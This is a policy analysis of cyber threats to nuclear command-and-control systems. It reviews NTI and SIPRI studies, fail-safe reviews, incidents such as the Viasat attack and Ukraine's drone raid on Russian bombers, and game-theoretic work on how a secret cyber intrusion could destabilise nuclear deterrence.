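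The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) relies on the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) for evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a board task force spent 18 months on the study and found that the Pentagon depended on "inherently insecure" computer architectures. The board finished collecting information by August 2012, so its evidence was six years old when NTI used it. James Gosler, a member of the board, was also in NTI's study group.

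Much had changed in those six years. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer report that the Navy and the Air Force were each spending about $500 million on improvements to strategic command and control, with cybersecurity among the priorities. The board had also published a second study, in 2017, which recommended a "thin line" of the most important nuclear and conventional strike systems that would keep working through a cyberattack. Federal News Network reported that the board also advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default". The board's advice makes sense only if engineers can protect a small number of vital systems well, and to that extent the board was more hopeful about technical measures than NTI.

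Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer still thought the board's account "more realistic" than the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's description of NC3 as "assured and effective". Both could be right, since a system can work today with no guarantee that it will keep working. The Pentagon and NTI disagreed mainly about what to do. The Pentagon proposed to strengthen its networks, while NTI also wanted changes to nuclear policy, above all more time for the president to decide. Neither published test results showing how well NC3 withstands attack.

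The study group debated one way to give the president more time to decide, which they called "decide under attack". On hearing of an incoming attack, the president would order a response that took effect only after a delay, perhaps ten hours, and perhaps only if someone confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and established who had fired them. Supporters said that this would allow the president to cancel if the warning proved false, while an enemy would still expect retaliation. Opponents feared that a president would give a delayed order too readily, that the cancellation might fail, or that news of the order would leak and provoke the attack it was meant to answer. The president might also be dead by the time the order took effect. The proposal also creates a cyber risk, because the cancellation would be one more message that an intruder could block. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concluded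 that the idea needed more study.

### Talks with Russian experts

The 2018 report recommended a dialogue with Russia, and NTI organised an unofficial one. American and Russian specialists first met in Moscow in 2019, then met online in 2020 and 2021, in full sessions and in small groups. NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue* names the co-organiser as the Institute for US and Canadian Studies (ISKRAN), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. NTI published the results in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), nineteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NTI's leaders admitted that the timing was far from favourable.

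The group had nine American and British participants and ten Russians. The Russians included Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and five of the ten worked at ISKRAN. Six of the nine Western participants had belonged to the 2018 study group, which helps explain why the Western view of the problem had changed little, but the Russian contribution was new. As before, participants commented on the draft but did not have to agree with all of it.

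NTI put six proposals to the two governments:

- Do not interfere with each other's nuclear weapons, NC3 or warning systems.
- Look for ways to reduce the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces.
- Keep improving the cybersecurity of nuclear systems, partly through fail-safe reviews.
- Share more information and communicate more, especially in a crisis.
- Require the same level of approval for a cyber operation that might disrupt another state's nuclear deterrent as for the use of a nuclear weapon.
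- Stop threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

NTI's proposals on communication address the scenario in which Russian commanders could not get through. The United States and Russia already have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up under a 1987 agreement. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe a line staffed around the clock for messages under 13 treaties and agreements. NTI considers these channels valuable but warns that leaders could not depend on them to reach each other in a nuclear crisis. It wants new, secure channels, and it wants officials to use the existing cyber hotline within hours of a suspicious incident.

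NTI also wants to revive a plan to share data on missile launches. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange warning data day and night. Disputes about taxes, legal liability and American missile defence stalled the project, and a second attempt in 2009 also failed. NTI suggests a virtual centre, which would avoid some of those problems and might include China. If it worked, American officers who saw an apparent missile attack could compare their data with Russia's. They would still have to decide whether to believe the Russians during an apparent attack, so the shared data would be most useful for dealing with accidents and third parties.

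The last proposal has a large exception. NTI argues that governments can answer cyberattacks by more proportionate means, but suggests that they might keep the option of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack that severely damages NC3 or warning systems, which is the kind of attack the whole dialogue was about. The exception may deter such attacks, but it also means that a state that blamed the wrong attacker could respond with nuclear weapons. NTI lists mistaken blame among the main dangers.

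### Should states promise to leave each other's nuclear systems alone?

NTI's proposed pledge covers spying as well as sabotage. If Russian technicians found American code in a system that carries launch orders, they might be unable to tell whether it was there to collect information or to cut the system off on the first day of a war. In a crisis, their leaders might assume it was meant for sabotage. If both countries stayed out of such systems altogether, neither would find the other's code in them.

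NTI thinks that little would be lost by giving up spying on these systems, because the information gained would be unlikely to be decisive. Intelligence agencies may well disagree. A government that fears a surprise attack has an interest in watching the network that would carry the attack order, and could be reassured by a sign that no order had gone out.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had argued for such a norm on different grounds in 2018. If states had promised not to attack nuclear systems, they wrote, a victim could more readily assume that a non-state group was behind an attack, and this might prevent escalation. But if that assumption were false, the norm would help any state that broke its promise escape blame.

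In the same 2018 report, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that a pledge would be hard to agree on and "essentially impossible to verify". Five years later, NTI made the pledge the first of its six proposals, while still describing reliable verification as very difficult or even impossible. NTI offers no solution in the later report, but it calls for research on monitoring and suggests that each country could start with a voluntary pledge of its own.

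The wording leaves other gaps. The promise would apply in peacetime and periods of tension, but NTI does not extend it to war. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer observe that armed forces have traditionally attacked command and communications systems early in a conventional conflict. The promise might therefore lapse just when an attack became most likely. A related promise not to help anyone else interfere covers only countries that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Read literally, that excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. NTI also acknowledges that a promise between two governments would not restrain a third party.

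The two countries would also have to agree on which systems were off limits. Some satellites carry both nuclear and conventional messages, and a government that named every system essential to its deterrent would give its rivals a list of targets. In 2018 Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggested separating nuclear from conventional systems instead, and warning that an attack on the nuclear ones would have serious consequences. They doubted this would be easy either, because engineers would have to keep checking for unintended connections. Some countries may also mix the systems on purpose, hoping the nuclear connection will deter an attack. By 2023 NTI accepted that complete separation would be expensive, and asked the two governments only to "evaluate" it.

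The proposal about approval looks more practical because it requires neither Russia's agreement nor any means of checking what Russia does. The president would have to approve any operation that might disturb another country's nuclear forces. This rule would not prevent an attack that the president wanted, but it would make it harder for a military or intelligence agency to cause a nuclear crisis without the president's knowledge. It would work only if planners recognised that the system they were about to enter had a nuclear role, which entanglement also makes difficult.

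### What a fail-safe review examines

A fail-safe device does no great harm when it breaks. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the phrase in nuclear planning to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a specific order, so they would not attack if the radio failed. This works less well for ballistic missiles, which cannot turn back.

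A fail-safe review examines whether a country's safeguards would still work as threats change. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, includes in its scope warhead design, the procedures for deciding on nuclear use, limits on the president's sole authority and even a no-first-use policy. He also mentions a system that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. Such a system might save millions of lives, but it would also give a saboteur a way to destroy missiles launched deliberately. This is the familiar conflict between making sure weapons "always" work when ordered and "never" work otherwise. NTI now wants reviews to cover AI as well (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*).

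The United States is the only government known to have carried out a comprehensive fail-safe review, and it has done two. Sam Nunn, then a senator, pressed for the first, which Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired from 1990 to 1992. According to Berghofer, it was meant to examine both protection against unauthorised use and the timely, reliable execution of authorised orders. NTI's *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the final report, lists five study groups, on policy, weapon systems, command and control, remote destruction, and control devices. The Pentagon has released only a redacted version of the final report.

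Andreasen credits the Kirkpatrick commission with more than fifty steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Outsiders can trace very few of them. Berghofer identifies one, the coded control devices that the Navy added to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. The change was substantial because the devices made it harder for a crew to launch on its own initiative.

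Congress ordered the second review in a defence law passed in December 2021. The law required an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, and cited new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. NTI had campaigned for the review. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* asked for reviewers from industry and science as well as government, a mandate to recommend policy changes as well as technical fixes, and oversight by Congress. The review ended in 2024.

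Very little is public about what the review found. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had made no public statement about it, and assumed Congress had not yet been briefed. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that Congress did receive a briefing. NTI is better placed to know because it worked with Congress on the law, though the briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found serious cyber weaknesses or whether anyone has fixed them.

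The great advantage of fail-safe reviews is that reviewers with security clearances can examine systems that think tanks can only read about. The reviews also require no treaty or inspections, which makes them attractive when governments are barely talking. Their main limitation as a way of reassuring other countries is their secrecy, because a rival has to take it on trust that a review happened and led to anything. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warned in 2018 that if the United States secured its own systems while others could not, the imbalance might be destabilising. An American review alone does not address that worry, and NTI has since tried to persuade the other nuclear-armed states to hold their own.

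### The promised study of other countries

Nunn first proposed reviews for every nuclear-armed state in March 2020. Since 2024, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and its European counterpart have held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, and published an agreed summary of each, according to the network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In February 2026, 75 senior figures signed a statement supporting stronger safeguards. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Three essential steps for reversing the slide to nuclear war* urged the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to commit to fail-safe before the treaty's 2026 review conference. The US government is the only one known to have completed a comprehensive review, though Berghofer assumes that France and Britain have strong safeguards.

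In 2018, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that a later phase of NTI's work would examine the vulnerabilities of other countries, but no such study seems to have followed. The dialogue report comes closest, since it covers Russia, but it describes Russian and American weaknesses together and in the same general terms. The campaign is not such a study either, because its workshops were about why governments should review their safeguards and how they might do so. That focus is understandable, since experts in Beijing or Islamabad would be unlikely to sign a public list of weak points in their own country's arsenal. The five countries in the workshop series did not include Russia, Israel or North Korea.

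## SIPRI's records of incidents and paths to escalation

Researchers at SIPRI have mostly started with incidents that have already happened and studied how governments and companies reacted, whereas NTI imagined four attacks and then looked for precedents. They also read official documents in Chinese, Russian and English, and bring together specialists from rival states. They have no list of weak points like the thirteen in the Chatham House paper, and few of their incidents involve nuclear weapons. Their work is most useful for understanding how states behave when a satellite or network goes wrong, which the other two institutions mostly had to imagine.

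### Sources in three languages

Much of this work comes from a project on Chinese, Russian and American cyber policy that the German Foreign Office funded. Its three researchers, Lora Saalman, Fei Su and Larisa Saveleva Dovgal, come from the United States, China and Russia respectively. Their *Cyber Posture Trends in China, Russia, the United States* (2022) challenges the common assumption that China and Russia think alike about cyberspace. Russian official documents stick to the term "information security", which covers influence on people's minds as well as attacks on machines. Chinese documents also use that term but increasingly discuss "cybersecurity" as well, much as American and European ones do.

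The Chinese texts also show a shift from "active defence", which means responding to an attack, to "proactive defence", which means taking offensive action in anticipation of one. Saalman and colleagues point out that an opponent might see pre-emption in what China regards as a continuous cycle of defence. That misunderstanding could make a discovered intrusion much more dangerous. Official texts are only a partial guide, because they show how a government describes its policy and not what its hackers do.

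The project also relied on discussions among specialists. In November 2022, SIPRI and a partner institute held a workshop in Washington for more than 30 Chinese, Russian, American and European specialists, including diplomats, lawyers, academics, and military and technical experts. SIPRI held similar meetings in Stockholm in June 2023 and September 2024, both under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for people from rival states to speak frankly, but it also means readers cannot judge how much a speaker knew.

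The experts were also less evenly spread than the list of countries suggests. The 2022 report names thirty institutions whose experts gave interviews or attended the workshop. About twenty are American, including US Cyber Command. Tsinghua University is the only clearly Chinese institution, and the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, is the only clearly Russian one. For Chinese and Russian views, the project's reading of documents is probably stronger evidence than its interviews and workshop.

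### Attacks, accidents and empty claims

In November 2023 the same three researchers published *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-building Measures*. Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reassure each other, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests. The mapping is the project's most closely related work to nuclear command and control, because satellites detect missile launches and carry military orders. Wan (2026) quotes its warning that incidents affecting satellites could "elicit conventional or even nuclear retaliation" if both sides had nuclear weapons, in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*.

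The mapping covers accidents as well as attacks. *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024) draws on it for an account of the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which had no attacker. Studying both together makes sense if the aim is to learn how officers react to a warning, because a false missile track may look the same on a screen whatever caused it. Accidents are much weaker evidence of how easily an intruder could get in. The table lists the 1983 alarm with three later incidents, all of which appear in an earlier paper from the project, *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* (Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal, 2023).

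| Incident | Cause | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Sensor error caused by sunlight | Nuclear early warning |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Deliberate attack, which Western governments blame on Russia | A commercial satellite network that served Ukraine |
| Roscosmos, March 2022 | Hackers' claim to have cut Russia off from its spy satellites | Probably only the space agency's documents |
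| Russian missile alert, February 2023 | Hackers broadcasting a bogus warning | Radio stations |

Only one of the four incidents is known to have reached a nuclear warning system, and it was an accident, not a deliberate attack. Saalman and colleagues fear that someone might mistake an incident like the bogus alert of 2023 for a real attack and respond with force. A false broadcast could frighten the public and perhaps confuse local officials, but Russian commanders get their warnings from satellites and radars, not from the radio, so it would not show them an incoming missile.

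The Roscosmos case shows that even a false claim can provoke a threat. A group called Network Battalion 65 announced that President Putin "no longer has control over spy satellites". The head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, denied it, but added that taking any country's satellites offline would be a cause for war. The group seems to have stolen documents, but Saalman and colleagues found no evidence that it controlled any satellites. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had warned in 2018 that falsely claiming to have planted code in a weapon might do as much harm as actually planting it.

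Any collection of public incidents will contain many boasts by activists, who want publicity, whereas satellite companies usually do not want it. Raju and Wan cite experts who say the space industry is reluctant to disclose or even acknowledge cyberattacks, partly to protect companies' reputations and partly because governments prefer to keep the information classified. A spy who got into a nuclear warning system would also have good reason to keep it secret, as would a government that discovered the intrusion. The most serious incidents are therefore the least likely to become public, and the absence of any known attack on nuclear warning is only mildly reassuring.

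Incident counts can rise when a database broadens its criteria, even if the danger has not grown. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, recorded 75 operations in June 2023, compared with a monthly average of 53. Part of the recent increase came from a rule change in March 2023, when the database began including every cyberattack on critical infrastructure, whether or not it had a link to politics or government.

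### Viasat, from the attack to the remedies

The attack on Viasat is the best documented of these. The American company's KA-SAT network provided broadband to Ukrainian government agencies and many other customers, and a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran it for Viasat. According to the British government, the attack came an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Modems inside Ukraine sent a flood of malicious traffic, and malware later named AcidRain knocked modems off the network.

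Saalman and colleagues say the flood of traffic delivered the malware. This is doubtful, since such a flood normally only blocks a channel. The security firm Sentinel Labs, whose analysis they cite, concluded that the malware arrived through the system for managing the modems. Like the firm, they call this a supply-chain attack, but that term usually means tampering before installation, and these modems were already in customers' hands.

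The attackers were probably aiming at the Ukrainian military's communications, but the attack also affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It disrupted emergency services in France, and operators in Germany lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines.

In March 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised satellite operators to use encryption and secure authentication and to monitor their logs. It also asked all organisations to report suspicious activity much more readily. On 10 May, more than ten weeks after the attack, the European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia, which did not accept responsibility. Governments may have reached that conclusion privately much sooner, but even a few days would be far too long for a president who has less than ten minutes to respond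 to a missile warning.

Viasat reportedly later worked with the US Air Force on networks that would combine commercial and government satellites, under a $50.8 million contract. Saalman and colleagues worry that this will make the company look less like a civilian bystander in a future war. A Russian delegate had already told a UN meeting in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

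Raju and Wan later proposed two measures relevant to such attacks: a hotline for incidents in space, which officials could use if they suspected interference with a satellite, and a commitment not to attack satellites that essential civilian services depend on. Neither would have helped much with the Viasat attack. A hotline can clear up an accident, but it is little use when the suspect acted deliberately and will not admit it.

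The commitment would have faced a legal difficulty, because French emergency services and Ukrainian government agencies relied on the same network. International humanitarian law protects civilian objects, but it allows attacks on something with both civilian and military uses if it qualifies as a military objective, and an attacker could have argued that KA-SAT did. Better maintenance would probably have been more useful than the commitment, since AcidRain exploited a known weakness.

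The KA-SAT attack is relevant to NC3 because it fits Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's observation that armed forces attack communications early in a conflict. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and nobody has suggested that KA-SAT carried nuclear orders, but in another war the first target might be a satellite that also carried nuclear messages.

### Spillover and mistaken blame

The Viasat attack is one of nine cases in the 2023 paper. Saalman and colleagues chose incidents that allegedly involved Chinese, Russian or American actors and in which the methods of ordinary cybercrime overlapped with the aims of war. For each incident, they recorded how companies, governments and, where relevant, international bodies responded. Because the project was meant to advise the European Union, they were particularly interested in attacks that spilled over into Europe.

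Their first case shows how easily people blame the wrong country. In September 2020 criminals locked thirty servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf and demanded a ransom. They seem to have hit the hospital by mistake, because their note was addressed to the city's Heinrich Heine University. Early reports pointed to Russia, but the culprits were Ukrainian. The case therefore belongs in a collection of Chinese, Russian and American incidents only because Russia was wrongly accused. Saalman and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the attack caused a death. They report that a patient who died was so ill that the attack was not necessarily to blame, but later they call it the first death from a cyberattack.

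The intent behind a cyberattack can be as hard to determine as the attacker's identity. In January 2022, a month before Russia's invasion, malware called WhisperGate destroyed data at Ukrainian ministries. It displayed ransom demands, which made it look like extortion, but included no way of restoring the data. Another program, FoxBlade, struck Ukraine just before the invasion and also turned up in Latvia and Lithuania, both NATO members. During a crisis, a government might mistake stray code of this kind for a deliberate attack on the alliance.

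The Colonial Pipeline case in the United States differed in that the company itself stopped the fuel as a precaution. In May 2021 criminals seeking money broke into the company's computers, and the company shut down its 8,850-kilometre fuel pipeline for about six days to keep the malware from reaching the equipment that controlled it. Fuel ran short and 17 states declared an emergency. A military that suspected an intruder in one of its communications links might similarly disconnect the link, causing the same loss of communication as a successful attack.

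Saalman and colleagues also quote the defence company Thales, which reported that the EU's share of the world's cyberattacks rose from 9.8% to 46.5% in 2022. Most of these attacks only flooded websites with traffic. CISA said that similar attacks by the pro-Russian group KillNet had made some websites temporarily less available. A huge increase in such attacks would be a nuisance, but it would be almost no evidence of danger to nuclear forces.

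The project benefits from having researchers who know Chinese. One of the nine cases is a 2022 intrusion at China's Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has reported links to the Chinese military. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 blamed the US National Security Agency and published detailed technical reports. A Chinese expert at the Stockholm workshop thought this was the first time that Beijing had backed a public accusation with such evidence from a private company. Chinese and Russian participants complained that foreigners paid little attention to attacks on their countries. A collection based only on English sources would probably show China and Russia mainly as attackers and leave out how threatened they feel.

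### Satellites with two jobs

Raju and Wan also examined how an attack in space might lead to nuclear war. China, Russia and the United States all use satellites for nuclear tasks such as early warning, and some of these satellites also serve conventional forces. An attacker that disabled one to hamper troops on the ground could also weaken the other side's ability to detect a nuclear attack. The victim might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and that it had to use its own nuclear weapons before they were destroyed.

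Raju and Wan think the lines are too blurred to count on everyone understanding this and leaving such a satellite alone, though they take that argument seriously. Governments are deliberately vague about which satellites they would fight over and how they would respond. They also value their satellites differently, so an attacker could easily misjudge how much one mattered to its owner. And a commander who was losing a conventional war might think the risk worth taking.

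No state has physically struck another's satellite, but jamming and cyberattacks against satellites are an established part of warfare. None of these attacks has led to nuclear use, which suggests that governments tolerate a good deal of electronic interference. However, this doesn't show how they would react to interference with a warning satellite during a war.

An accidental satellite fault could also lead to escalation. Satellites often malfunction, and experts used to attribute failures to natural causes such as radiation. Many more states and private groups can now interfere with satellites, so officials may suspect an attack even in peacetime. A hotline would be much more useful in such a case than it would have been in the Viasat case, because a government that had done nothing would have strong reason to answer.

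An issue brief from the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, questions how dangerous entanglement is, arguing that the supposed reasons for nuclear escalation are logically inconsistent. This argument has some merit, because a country that lost a shared satellite would still have to decide to start a nuclear war against an opponent that could retaliate. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes the wider debate as full of contradictory assumptions, including about whether entanglement makes rivals more careful or creates a new path to accidental war.

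Raju and Wan share NTI's first proposal, a promise not to attack or disrupt other states' NC3. They admit that full verification would be difficult but suggest checking a limited number of sites with existing surveillance, modelled on the US–Russian treaty New START. This might work for physical attacks, but it would not work for cyberattacks because surveillance satellites cannot see malware inside a command centre.

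Compliance with Raju and Wan's proposal on close approaches in orbit would be easier to check. Chinese, Russian and American satellites have approached one another without warning in geostationary orbit, where states keep many of their most valuable satellites. Raju and Wan want states to stop approaching one another's satellites without consent, and to exchange information if it happens anyway. Other countries can track a satellite's movements, so they would have a fair chance of noticing a breach.

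Raju and Wan also discuss making satellites more resilient. The United States has been spreading its military functions over more satellites in lower orbits and separating nuclear from conventional missions. Separating the missions would reduce entanglement, though NTI had considered this expensive. But rivals might see such measures as strengthening deterrence, so Raju and Wan advise governments to explain what they are doing.

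### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

In June 2025 Ukraine showed how hard it can be to attack conventional forces without hitting nuclear ones. In an operation called Spider Web, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, the agents used Russia's mobile phone network to launch the drones remotely. Wan writes that there were 117 drones, each reportedly costing no more than a few thousand dollars.

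The targets were long-range bombers of the kind that Russia had used to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, and that can also carry nuclear missiles. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* explains that the same crews train for both missions and that only the missile on the aircraft differs. Ukraine therefore could not have destroyed Russia's conventional bombers without also destroying nuclear ones.

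Estimates of the damage vary. Wan writes that 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers were disabled, citing an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. Ukraine claimed to have damaged 41 aircraft, including some that Russia uses for nuclear command and control. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* assumes that Russia lost about 20 bombers, which it calculates as at least 18% of the fleet. By the same calculation, Wan's figure would be about 9% to 12%. Wan also writes that the raid "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces. That seems too strong, since the raid left the missiles in silos and submarines untouched.

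Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, and some military bloggers called for one, but officials did not. Their restraint is evidence that an attack on entangled forces won't always lead quickly to nuclear war, but it would be risky to generalise from it. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv might conclude it could also attack missile bases or submarine facilities without provoking a major response, although bombers are less central to Russia's nuclear forces than missiles and submarines.

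The raid provides very little evidence about whether an intruder could put false missiles on a Russian warning screen or stop a launch order from getting through, although it is sometimes discussed alongside cyberattacks. The drones did their damage with explosives, and their operators controlled them over a public phone network. The published accounts mention no break-in to a Russian military computer, and even the claim about command aircraft concerns physical damage.

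### Wan's new paths to nuclear use

Wan starts from Spider Web and argues that war now combines land, sea and air operations with space, cyber and information operations, and that this creates new paths to nuclear use. The older fear was that conventional attacks might make a country think its nuclear forces were about to be destroyed. Wan thinks this can now happen in more ways and that more countries can cause it, including some without nuclear weapons.

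Much of the danger comes from a lack of precedent. If one country manoeuvres close to another's satellite or enters its networks, the two may have very different ideas of how serious this is, and so may ministries within the same government. Small incidents may also add up, and a country that ignored ten might react violently to the eleventh. Wan is particularly worried that governments' confidence in their ability to control escalation may encourage them to take more risks.

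Third parties can also complicate escalation. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use against aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one. Russia's response to Spider Web could therefore have depended heavily on whether Moscow believed the West had helped. Ukraine reportedly had not told Washington about the operation in advance, but what mattered for escalation was what Russian leaders thought. False reports can also influence such beliefs, and Wan cites the AI-generated stories that circulated during the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025.

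Wan's examples show that these paths are possible, but not how likely they are to lead to nuclear use. Wan sees Viasat, Spider Web and the India–Pakistan conflict as warnings, though all three stopped well short of nuclear use. A more optimistic reader could see them as evidence that leaders recognise the nuclear threshold even in confusing circumstances. There are too few cases to tell which reading is right.

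Wan's proposals mostly aim to get governments talking before a crisis. He wants nuclear-armed states to say what they think threatens strategic stability, because he suspects that calling the risks "unpredictable" lets them avoid responsibility for their own policies. He also wants states to discuss these risks in regional forums, involve private companies such as SpaceX, and track new technologies more systematically. He thinks the talks should cover more than NC3, since leaders' decisions also depend on what is happening around it.

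The most practical suggestion is to update existing agreements. In 2021 Norway and Russia revised their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. Wan thinks states could similarly update the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, and build on talks that Russia and the United States began in 2021 about putting NC3 off limits to cyber operations. But the Norwegian–Russian revision and the 2021 talks both predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Wan acknowledges that many of the older arrangements for exchanging military information have since broken down.

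Wan also asks states to map how a crisis might escalate and to compare their views on which actions would be most provocative. Because rivals are barely talking, he suggests that the more detailed discussions begin among like-minded countries, using war games and joint exercises. This is realistic, but rivals are more likely than allies to mistake one another's satellite manoeuvres or intrusions for the start of a nuclear attack. Wan hopes that what the allies agree on can become a basis for negotiations with rivals when relations improve.

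## Academic studies of how a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use

Wan identified new paths to nuclear use but could not say how likely a government was to take one. Several academics have studied the incentives involved, asking what a government would gain by breaking into a rival's nuclear systems and how the rival would react if it found out. They have no publicly confirmed case to study, so their conclusions depend heavily on whether each step in their reasoning is believable.

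### Why states would rather disable than enable

Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) distinguishes enabling attacks from disabling ones. A summary on the Engineering Ethics Blog (2018) notes that disabling attacks could be just as dangerous as enabling ones, which are the kind films mostly show.

Futter, who like Herbert Lin belonged to NTI's study group, expects states to prefer disabling attacks and non-state groups to prefer enabling ones. A government at war wants the enemy's missiles to stay in their silos, and would be foolish to provoke a launch that might hit its own cities. A terrorist group might want the launch. Disabling attacks are more likely, however, because governments are much better able to break into a nuclear system.

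Futter argues in *Managing the Cyber Nuclear Nexus* (2019) that most of what people call cyberattacks is really nuisance, activism, crime, spying or the theft of commercial secrets, and that only some of these incidents directly concern nuclear weapons.

There are two main arguments that a cyberattack that successfully disables nuclear missiles may not make nuclear war less likely, even though those missiles cannot be launched. The attacker may become too bold, or the defender may become too frightened.

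### A weapon that its owner cannot reveal

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) make the argument about boldness in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, which they wrote for a Stanford workshop and published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017. They mostly agree with sceptics who think that people exaggerate cyberwar, but make an exception for attacks on NC3.

Gartzke and Lindsay base their argument on a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. A state can show off its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, whereas a cyber weapon becomes much less useful once it is revealed. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés, and an enemy who had studied them closely still could not have stopped them all. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because both sides could see roughly how destructive a war would be.

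A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw that the other side has not noticed. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A country that has found a way to disable a rival's nuclear command system therefore cannot reveal it without risking the advantage, so the rival does not know that its position has weakened.

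Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States about the attack it could make, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet and could not credibly promise not to.

### A crisis with invented numbers

In an invented example, two nuclear-armed countries dispute an island that is worth 10 to the attacker. The attacker would lose 100 if the defender retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attacker has secretly broken into the defender's command system and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the defender could retaliate. Its expected loss is therefore 5 (5% of 100), which is less than the 10 it would gain, so it presses on.

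The defender doesn't know about the break-in and puts the chance of retaliation at 95%. It assumes that the attacker thinks the same and so expects to lose 95 over an island worth 10. The defender concludes that the attacker is bluffing and stands firm. Neither country backs down, because each is waiting for the other to do so.

| State of the flaw | Attacker's estimate of retaliation | Defender's estimate | Attacker's expected result | What the defender thinks the attacker expects |
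|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 5% | 95% | +5 | −85 |
| Disclosed but not repaired | 5% | 5% | +5 | +5 |
| Disclosed and repaired | 95% | 95% | −85 | −85 |

If the attacker proved that the flaw existed, the defender would also use the 5% figure and would have good reason to give up the island. But the defender would then try to repair the flaw, and once it succeeded, both countries would use the 95% figure and the attacker would have to back down. A vague hint would not help, because a country that had found no flaw could give the same hint. The attacker therefore keeps quiet, and the two countries continue to disagree about who is stronger.

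In this example, the attacker should press on only if it estimates the chance of retaliation at below 10%. Even a remarkable intrusion that cut the chance from 95% to 50% would leave the attacker with an expected loss of 50 for a gain of 10. If the loss from retaliation were 1,000 instead of 100, the attacker would need to be more than 99% sure of avoiding retaliation.

This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's view that the most dangerous rivalry is between a strong country and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, and that governments will be more careful with a rival that has a large arsenal. Their other example, Israel and Iran, fits less well because Iran had no nuclear weapons to disable.

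The attacker's 5% is also a guess. A military can test a missile on a range, but it cannot easily test a cyber weapon designed for one network without risking the weapon's discovery. If the true chance of retaliation were 30%, the attacker in the example would be accepting an expected loss of 30 to gain 10, while believing that the gain outweighed the risk.

### What happens if the defender finds out

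Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what would happen if the defender discovered an intrusion, or wrongly believed it had. The table gives the results they expect during a nuclear crisis.

| What the defender believes | If someone has broken in | If nobody has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| There is no intrusion | War | Deterrence works |
| There is an intrusion that it cannot repair | The defender gives way, or uses its weapons before it loses them | The same, although the threat is a bluff |
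| There was an intrusion, but it has repaired the damage | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a government that discovers an intrusion in its command system may decide to compromise, because it learns that it is weaker than it thought. They accept that it could panic instead, as many writers assume it would. They consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous. An attacker that used its advantage to force a deal would have to act quickly, and the defender could reject the deal once it had repaired its systems.

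Alliances complicate this further, because a country that relies on an ally's nuclear protection may take risks it would avoid if it knew that the ally's weapons might not work.

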